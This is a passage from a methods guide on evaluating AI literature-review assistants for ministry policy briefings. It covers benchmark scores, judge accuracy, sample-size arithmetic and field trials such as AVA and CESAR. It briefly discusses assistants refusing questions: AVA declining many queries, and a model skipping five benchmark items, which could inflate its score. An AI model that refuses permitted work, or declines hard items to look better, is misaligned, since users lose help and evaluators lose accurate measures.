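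The judge's accuracy is probably somewhat overstated too. Jung and colleagues compared many combinations of model, prompt and settings on the doctors' facts, then reported the best combination's results on the same facts. They left out the six examples used in the prompt, but a fresh set of facts would have been a fairer test. The choice of settings mattered, since having the same judge reason at greater length lowered its score on the precision task from 0.84 to 0.71.

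The doctors' set contained only 19 contradicted facts. Even if a judge recognised 17 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 69% to 97%. A policy team should therefore collect extra examples of the errors it cares about most. It can write some itself by reversing the direction of the effect in true statements.

Rare errors raise another problem, because false alarms can outnumber real errors:

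observed rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 5% of claims have the wrong sign, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the correct claims. It will report an error rate of about 9% (4.5% + 4.75%), and more than half of its flags will be wrong. A person can correct for this by checking every flagged sign error, plus a random sample of the claims the judge passed. If 60 briefings contain 30 facts each and the judge flags 6%, there are 108 flagged facts to check, which takes about 11 hours at six minutes each.

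### What SciConBench found

Jung and colleagues ran each system on the open web and in the clean room. They also tested three models closed-book. The table shows F1 for the main systems, all from 2025.

| System | Closed-book | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini deep research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
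| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

The best clean-room score was 0.337. When Jung and colleagues submitted the Cochrane reviewers' own conclusions as if an assistant had written them, the score was 0.95, so the scoring method lowers scores only slightly. The 0.95 is not a human benchmark, because a second expert team working independently would choose different details and words, and nobody has measured what such a team would score.

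Blocking leakage lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.17 in all eight systems. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the open-web performance came from finding the answer. They are probably right, because the filters acted on 50% to 82% of Google searches in most systems. But the filters also removed some legitimate evidence, so the drop is best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of leakage. A placebo filter could separate the two causes by removing the same number of relevant pages that don't contain the answer. If scores fell just as far, lost evidence would explain the drop.

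Every evaluation of an assistant should include a closed-book run, in which the model cannot search, to test whether searching improves its conclusions. In the clean room, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same as it had closed-book, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than they had closed-book. Four newer open models had clean-room scores within about 0.02 of their closed-book scores. Searching may have changed what the models wrote, but it did not bring their conclusions noticeably closer to the reviewers'.

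Precision was low mainly because o3 deep research stated many facts that the reviews did not address. In the clean room, the reviews supported 45% of its facts, contradicted 6% and did not address the other 49%. It wrote about 30 facts per conclusion, whereas the reviewers' conclusions contained about 10. The objection that a fact can be true but absent from the review is therefore a serious one against the precision score. It doesn't explain the low recall, because extra facts don't reduce recall, and o3 deep research missed about two-thirds of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. Some of those missing facts may be calls for further research, which an official could do without.

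In the clean room, 73% of o3 deep research's conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact. Such figures depend heavily on the length of the conclusions. GPT-5.1 had a lower share of contradicted facts than Gemini 3 Pro (4.5% compared with 6.3%), but 81% of its conclusions contained at least one, compared with 61% of Gemini's, because it wrote more than twice as many facts. An evaluation should report both the share of facts that are contradicted and the share of conclusions that contain at least one contradicted fact.

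Jung and colleagues also tested three consumer tools on the same questions without filters. Google AI Mode scored 0.361, Google AI Overview 0.384 and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, 0.522. These scores are best compared with those in the open-web column, since the tools could have found the reviews themselves. Between 51% and 59% of the tools' conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact.

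Newer models do better, though not uniformly. Each month, SciConBench tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories and posts the results on an online dashboard. In September 2026, on 185 recent reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room. The other six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The questions differ from those in the first test, so the rise from 0.337 is only a rough measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall (0.481) and the lowest precision (0.264) of the seven. An analyst who wants full coverage and will check the details might reasonably prefer it to models with a higher F1.

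It is unclear how far these scores apply to policy questions. Public health and epidemiology made up 18% of the first 268 questions, and topic made little difference to most systems' scores. But nearly every system did worse on reviews of what an intervention does than on other kinds of review. This is discouraging for ministries, because most of their questions are about the effects of interventions.

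### Set the sample size and the pass mark

The number of questions determines how small a difference between two assistants the evaluation can detect. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, Jung and colleagues used this formula:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(variance of the difference between the two scores ÷ number of questions)

The variance in a pilot was 0.0457, so 268 questions are enough to detect a difference in F1 of about 0.037. With 60 questions, the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.08. By the same calculation, the 185 questions in the September results are enough to establish GPT-6.1 Sol's lead but not to rank the other six models.

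Rare, serious errors need a different calculation. The rule of three gives an upper limit for the true error rate when a test finds no errors:

upper limit = 3 ÷ number of claims checked

If the unit checks 60 claims and finds no sign errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%, because an assistant with that rate would get all 60 signs right 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). To show that the rate is below 5%, the unit needs to check about 60 claims if it finds no errors, 93 if it finds one, or 124 if it finds two.

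These figures assume that the claims are independent, but claims in the same briefing are not. An assistant that misreads one study may get several signs wrong at once. If the 60 claims come from 12 briefings with five claims each, and errors within a briefing have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 claims provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. The upper limit is then 9%. Checking one or two claims in each of many briefings is more informative than checking every claim in a few.

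The pass mark should depend on what happens to the output. In the RAISE framework, the acceptable level of performance depends on how much harm an error could do and how closely people oversee the tool. A ministry can make this concrete by calculating the error rate at which checking a claim is no longer worth the cost:

break-even error rate = cost of checking a claim ÷ (cost of an error × share of errors the check catches)

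If a check costs £40, an undetected error costs £4,000 on average, and checkers catch half the errors, checking breaks even at an error rate of 2%. Before letting claims through unchecked, the unit would want evidence that the true rate is below 2%, which requires about 150 independent claims without an error. An assistant with a higher error rate could still be useful for drafts that an analyst checks.

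The unit should also give some of the questions to analysts without the assistant, under the usual deadline, and score their briefings the same way. An assistant that gets 4% of signs wrong looks poor next to a Cochrane review but good next to a rushed analyst who gets 8% wrong. Testing whether analysts do better with the assistant than without it requires a separate field trial.

### Repeat the runs

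One run per question can't show whether a good answer was luck. FORRT's *How to Test AI Research Tools*, a teaching worksheet, has learners run the same literature search repeatedly. A policy team can run each question three times in new sessions and report how often all three runs reach the same conclusion (increase, decrease or no effect). An assistant that answers "increase" twice and "no effect" once to the same question is less useful than its average score suggests.

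Even so, new questions add more than repeated runs. Suppose scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and between runs of the same question with one of 0.1. The standard error of the average is then:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 questions, one run each | 60 | 0.029 |
| 60 questions, three runs each | 180 | 0.027 |
| 180 questions, one run each | 180 | 0.017 |

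If good questions are scarce, three runs of a subset are enough to measure stability.

The unit must also repeat the evaluation whenever the model changes, which may happen without notice. SciConBench combines a fixed core set of questions with new panels drawn from each month's reviews. The core set lets the researchers compare models over time, and the new panels guard against scores inflated by training on the old answers. A ministry could keep 60 fixed questions and add ten new ones each quarter. If scores rise on the fixed questions but not on the new ones, a likely explanation is that the old answers have leaked into the model's training data.

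### Report the evaluation

The report should let another team repeat the test and let an official judge whether it applies to her own use of the assistant. It should contain:

- the intended use, the pass mark and the date on which the team fixed them;
- the assistant's name, version, settings and prompts, with the dates of every run;
- the source of the questions and the answer key, and how often the experts who wrote or checked the key disagreed;
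- the filters, the number of results they blocked and any leaks found in the logs;
- the scores for sign, certainty, scope and omitted null findings, each with its margin of error;
- the closed-book and unfiltered results;
- the judge's accuracy on facts it had not seen during development;
- questions the assistant refused or failed to answer, and how the team scored them;
- who paid for the evaluation and any links to the developer.

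The team should publish the score twice, once with refusals left out and once with refusals counted as failures. In the September results, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer for 5 of the 185 questions, and its published score covers only the other 180. Five refusals hardly affect the average, but an assistant that declined the hardest fifth of the questions could look much better than it is.

Finally, for every sign error, the team should print the assistant's full sentence beside the finding in the answer key. An official can then see at once whether the errors would have changed her decision, which she may not be able to judge from a 3% error rate.

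## Testing what happens when analysts use the assistant

An assistant can pass its evaluation and still not improve a ministry's briefings, because an analyst works on each draft before an official reads it. She may catch the assistant's errors, miss them or stop looking for them. Suppose one assistant gets 10% of its claims wrong and analysts catch 30% of the errors, so 7% of the claims that reach the official are wrong. A second assistant gets 12% wrong but shows the source passage for each claim, which helps analysts catch half of the errors, so only 6% of the claims that reach the official are wrong.

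The main danger is over-reliance, also called automation bias, in which people stop checking a system because it is usually right. A more accurate assistant could make this worse, since an analyst who has found no error in fifty claims has little reason to check the next one.

### The AVA field evaluation

AVA is a World Bank research assistant for people who work in policy and development. It answers only from a curated library of over 4,000 World Bank reports and links its claims to the exact page. Before it replies, one of its models measures what share of the claims have direct support and how far independent sources agree. If either score is too low, AVA declines to answer, explains why and suggests another question. It declined 40% to 70% of queries when the library held about 50 reports, and under 10% after the library grew.

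Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, randomised 2,764 registrants into two groups. One group of 2,212 got access to the assistant at once, and the other 552 people got none during the study, which ended in August 2025. A final survey recorded lower and upper estimates of the hours AI tools had saved each person in the last week. It also covered the number of major outputs completed and the quality of the work.

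| Comparison | Difference in hours saved, lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Access against no access (randomised) | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.2) | −0.8 (−2.2 to 0.7) |
| Returning users against one-session users (not randomised) | +1.8 (−0.2 to 3.9) | +3.3 (−0.4 to 7.0) |

The randomised comparison found no time saving and no increase in output. The abstract instead features the second comparison and reports a gain of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, but the results table gives smaller figures. On the lower estimate, returning users reported saving about an hour less a week at the end of the study than at the start. The comparison favours them only because the saving reported by one-session users fell by nearly three hours. People who found AVA useful were also more likely to return, so the gap may not be an effect of using it.

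The null result is weak evidence too. Only 11% of the people with access completed the final survey, compared with 22% of those without, so the two groups of respondents may no longer be comparable. In that survey, 80% of the respondents without access had used another AI service in the past week, compared with 24% of AVA's users, so the trial mostly tested AVA against ChatGPT and similar tools.

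Nobody scored the participants' conclusions, so the trial can't show whether AVA led anyone to a better answer about a policy. Of the 118 users who answered the final survey, 82% agreed that AVA's insights were accurate and trustworthy, and 76% agreed that it had improved their work, but a user who missed an error could still agree with both statements.

Interviews with 20 users suggest that they followed citations selectively, mostly when a claim was surprising or numerical. None reported a mismatch between a claim and its source. Selective checking is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors that sound right. If an analyst already expects transfers to work and the model's prior favours the same conclusion, the claim she is least likely to check is also the one most likely to come from that prior rather than the sources. Karnatak and colleagues warn about automation bias but did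 not measure it. An assistant that declines to answer doesn't fully protect users either, since one said he would turn to Google after repeated refusals.

### A small comparison of conclusions

In 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* compared two researchers who reviewed the evidence on how the spread of technology affects British growth and productivity. Both had the same briefing and inclusion criteria. One used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2, Elicit and Consensus, and the other used no AI.

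The AI-assisted review took 23% less time overall than the human review, but the government departments that commissioned it judged its first draft weaker. According to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025), revising that draft took 27.5 hours, compared with 18.25 for the human draft. The reviews shared only 4 references; another 16 appeared only in the human review and 18 only in the AI-assisted one. Two of the three conclusions were similar in theme.

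The comparison had only one researcher on each side, so nobody can separate the effect of the tools from the differences between the two people. Two researchers working without AI might also have had few references in common. The comparison does show why a trial should keep timing the work after the first draft, since stopping there would have exaggerated the time saved.

### Evaluations of AI across the stages of a review

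*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports a two-year blinded evaluation of AI systems working on medical reviews under expert oversight. The researchers compared the systems' output with datasets people had produced for completed reviews.

| Stage | Amount tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | 20,594 records | Kept 89% to 98% of eligible records and rejected 68% to 89% of the others |
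| Screening full texts | 2,066 papers | Kept at least 99% of eligible papers and rejected 6% to 22% of the others |
| Data extraction | 51,352 data points | Median completeness 92%, median accuracy 100% |
| Describing a table in prose | 9 texts | Experts rated all but one "good" or "medium" |

The researchers deliberately set full-text screening to keep almost every paper, so a person would still have to read most of the ineligible ones. The extraction results are impressive, but they were less complete for papers with many subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. Leaving out non-significant results can inflate the average effect, just as missing studies can, and a person who checks only the extracted numbers will not notice the omission.

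Other platforms do much worse. A November 2026 conference abstract, *EVALUATING AI-ASSISTED LITERATURE REVIEW PLATFORMS AT TASK-LEVEL AGAINST HUMAN-LED BASELINES*, reports extraction accuracy of 30% to 81%. A good result for one system is therefore little help in judging another.

On 3 December, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* (2026) covered a paper by Oxford and Imperial College London academics that found AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster. The universities and the figure match *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026). Its researchers built a system called AgentSLR and tested five models against expert reviews of dangerous infectious diseases. AgentSLR took 20 hours per disease with the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human labour.

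The 20 hours cover only the machine's running time. People would also need time to correct the output, because no model scored above 0.67 out of 1 for extracting the right details. Six epidemiologists rated the system's competence from 1 (incompetent) to 7 (fit to work alone). It averaged 4.2 on disease parameters, 3.9 on outbreaks and 2.8 on transmission models. The system repeatedly confused a paper's own findings with earlier work it cited, which could lead a synthesis to count the same evidence twice. The researchers did not test the final written conclusions, and they call for future work to measure directly how much such systems help people. The paper's extraction scores don't support the claim in an abstract for a July 2026 workshop, *AgentSLR* (2026), that the performance was "comparable to human researchers".

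### CESAR

*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing AI inside real reviews. For abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, it compares people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone.

*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides by Gartlehner, describes a plan to allocate tools at random across 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The team chose its first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. It can drop a tool that performs badly and add a new one without restarting the study, as in some drug trials during the pandemic. RTI International, one of Gartlehner's two institutions, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge, and he declares no personal interest in either company.

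The study drops a tool if it finds fewer than 80% of eligible records in screening, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is below 95%. It also drops a tool if more than 3% of the data it extracts contain major errors, meaning ones that could lead to a wrong conclusion. The screening limits are easy to meet in a small sample. A tool that finds 45 of 50 eligible records has a Wilson interval of 79% to 96%, so it would stay in the study despite missing one record in ten. The screening limits come from a survey of what users expect and don't measure how much harm an error does.

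CESAR's most valuable outcome may be its measure of how errors change pooled estimates and certainty ratings. Cochrane describes CESAR as the first study that aims to quantify this effect. The team aimed for results in late 2026, but only the protocol appears to be public so far. The full results won't show whether analysts write better causal conclusions, because the study stops at data extraction.

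### A trial that would answer the question

A ministry could run the missing trial itself. The UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2024) already tells evaluators to consider an experiment before any other method.

The ministry would randomly assign analysts to work with or without the assistant. All of them would answer the same eight policy questions under the same deadline. Each question would have a reference review, which filters would exclude from the analysts' searches. The ministry would also have to decide which tools the analysts without the assistant may use. The trial would test whether AI helps if those analysts can't use any AI, and whether this assistant is worth buying if they can use the usual chatbots.

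In the assistant group, two of each analyst's eight drafts contain a planted error, and the questions with planted errors vary between analysts. Some errors reverse a sign or turn "may raise" into "raises". Others can imitate faults found in real AI syntheses. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire 2026) reports that two experts who rated three AI tools' syntheses blind found faults including unsupported claims, misquotations and exaggerated consensus. The ministry tells analysts beforehand that drafts may contain mistakes. Afterwards, it explains the planted errors and deletes the drafts that contain them.

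Experts who don't know which group a briefing came from score three things:

- whether the final sign matches the reference review;
- whether the stated certainty is too high, too low or right;
- the share of planted errors the analyst corrected, along with the share of correct claims she made wrong.

The last score needs both parts, because an analyst who rejected everything would catch every planted error. These invented results show how to read the sign score.

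| Condition | Final briefings with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 15% |
| Assistant, draft has the right sign | 5% |
| Assistant, draft has the wrong sign | 45% |

A correct draft prevents 10 percentage points of errors and a wrong one adds 30. The assistant helps overall if its drafts have the wrong sign less often than this:

break-even error rate = gain from a right draft ÷ (gain from a right draft + loss from a wrong draft)

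Here that is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%. If the earlier evaluation found that 3% of real drafts have the wrong sign, analysts with the assistant would get about 6% wrong (0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 45%), well below 15%. The planted errors are deliberately more common than real ones, so the ministry must reweight the results this way before reporting an average.

The trial needs about 137 independent briefings per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 5%. But briefings by the same analyst resemble each other. If each analyst gets six unaltered drafts and the correlation between the resulting briefings is 0.1, each group needs about 206 briefings, or roughly 35 analysts.

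The ministry should run the trial in paid working hours so that it doesn't lose most of its participants, as the AVA study did. Software should record how long participants take, including time spent on revisions. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) found time on task hard to track consistently in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, where people verified a model's extractions in six ongoing reviews. The trial could also have half the assistant group write a provisional answer before opening the assistant's draft, to test whether seeing the model's answer first makes its errors harder to notice.

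### Ways of dividing the work

A ministry can have a person check every causal claim, have a person check only those that software flags, or let a second model audit and correct the claims by itself. Suppose a batch of briefings contains 100 causal claims, of which 10 are wrong. A person takes 15 minutes to check each claim and catches 60% of the wrong ones she checks. The second model flags 8 of the 10 wrong claims and 9 of the 90 correct ones.

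| Division of work | Person's time | Original errors left | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person checks everything | 25 hours | 4 | Plausible errors, and more of them as she tires |
| Person checks flagged claims | 4¼ hours | 5.2 | Errors that the second model didn't flag |
| Second model corrects by itself | Almost none | 2, plus up to 9 new ones | Errors both models share, and its own false alarms |

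The figures are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. If including the relevant passage with each flag raises the person's success rate from 60% to 90%, only 2.8 errors remain. Flagging then leaves fewer errors than full checking and takes a sixth of the time. The success rate could also fall if people assume that unflagged claims are safe and flagged ones are probably false alarms. In Li and colleagues' study of risk-of-bias judgements, two clinicians who checked everything caught fewer than half of a model's errors, so even 60% may be too high.

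The auditor should work in a new session from the cited studies and answer the question about causation that made the models' conclusions cautious again in Okumura's experiment. A model from another developer is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes, though most of the models in the ideology study leaned in the same ideological direction. As with an LLM judge, a person should also read a random sample of the claims the auditor passes.

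All three arrangements miss studies that never reached the draft, so some of the saved time should go into the search. In AgentSLR's tests, gpt-oss-120b kept 81% of the eligible articles when it screened abstracts and then full texts. When people screened the abstracts first, it kept 92%. Letting the model skip the abstracts and read every full text kept 89% without any human work, but raised the cost of converting the papers to text from $37 to $303. This recovered most of the articles that human screening would have, but also brought in more irrelevant papers.

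### How much to automate

The case for fuller automation starts with how long human reviews take and how many errors they contain. Abogunrin, in *The evidence synthesis landscape*, cites a 2018 case study in which a review took 66 weeks and 881 person-hours. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, most of them minor. *Improving Evidence Synthesis with Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI-assisted extraction was 97% accurate, better than human extraction, and that some tasks took up to 99% less time. A review that arrives after the minister has decided can't inform the decision, and a ministry that insists on checking every line may end up with fewer and older reviews.

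Requiring a person's approval can also create false confidence. If analysts catch only one planted error in ten, their approval adds delay but very little protection. The money spent on their review might do more good if it paid for a second search or repeated runs.

The case for human oversight depends on the kind of errors AI makes as well as how many. Abogunrin warns that AI errors may be systematic and harder to detect. Fifty analysts who each misjudge a tenth of their studies will mostly misjudge different ones, whereas fifty ministries that use the same model may all overrate the same policy. A person also has to answer for the briefing, since the standard-setters hold authors responsible for any AI they use. The strongest results for automation are for screening and extraction, where a checker can look up the right answer. They are little evidence that AI can judge whether a causal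 conclusion is justified.

*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) proposes matching the level of automation to the difficulty and risk of each task. For policy briefings, that would mean automating the search, first extraction and arithmetic soon, with spot checks. A person should keep judging the identification strategies of the main studies and the wording of the conclusion until a trial shows that this human review adds nothing. If analysts miss most of the planted errors in the trial, the ministry should first change how they check, for example by showing them the source passage before the assistant's claim, and then test them again.
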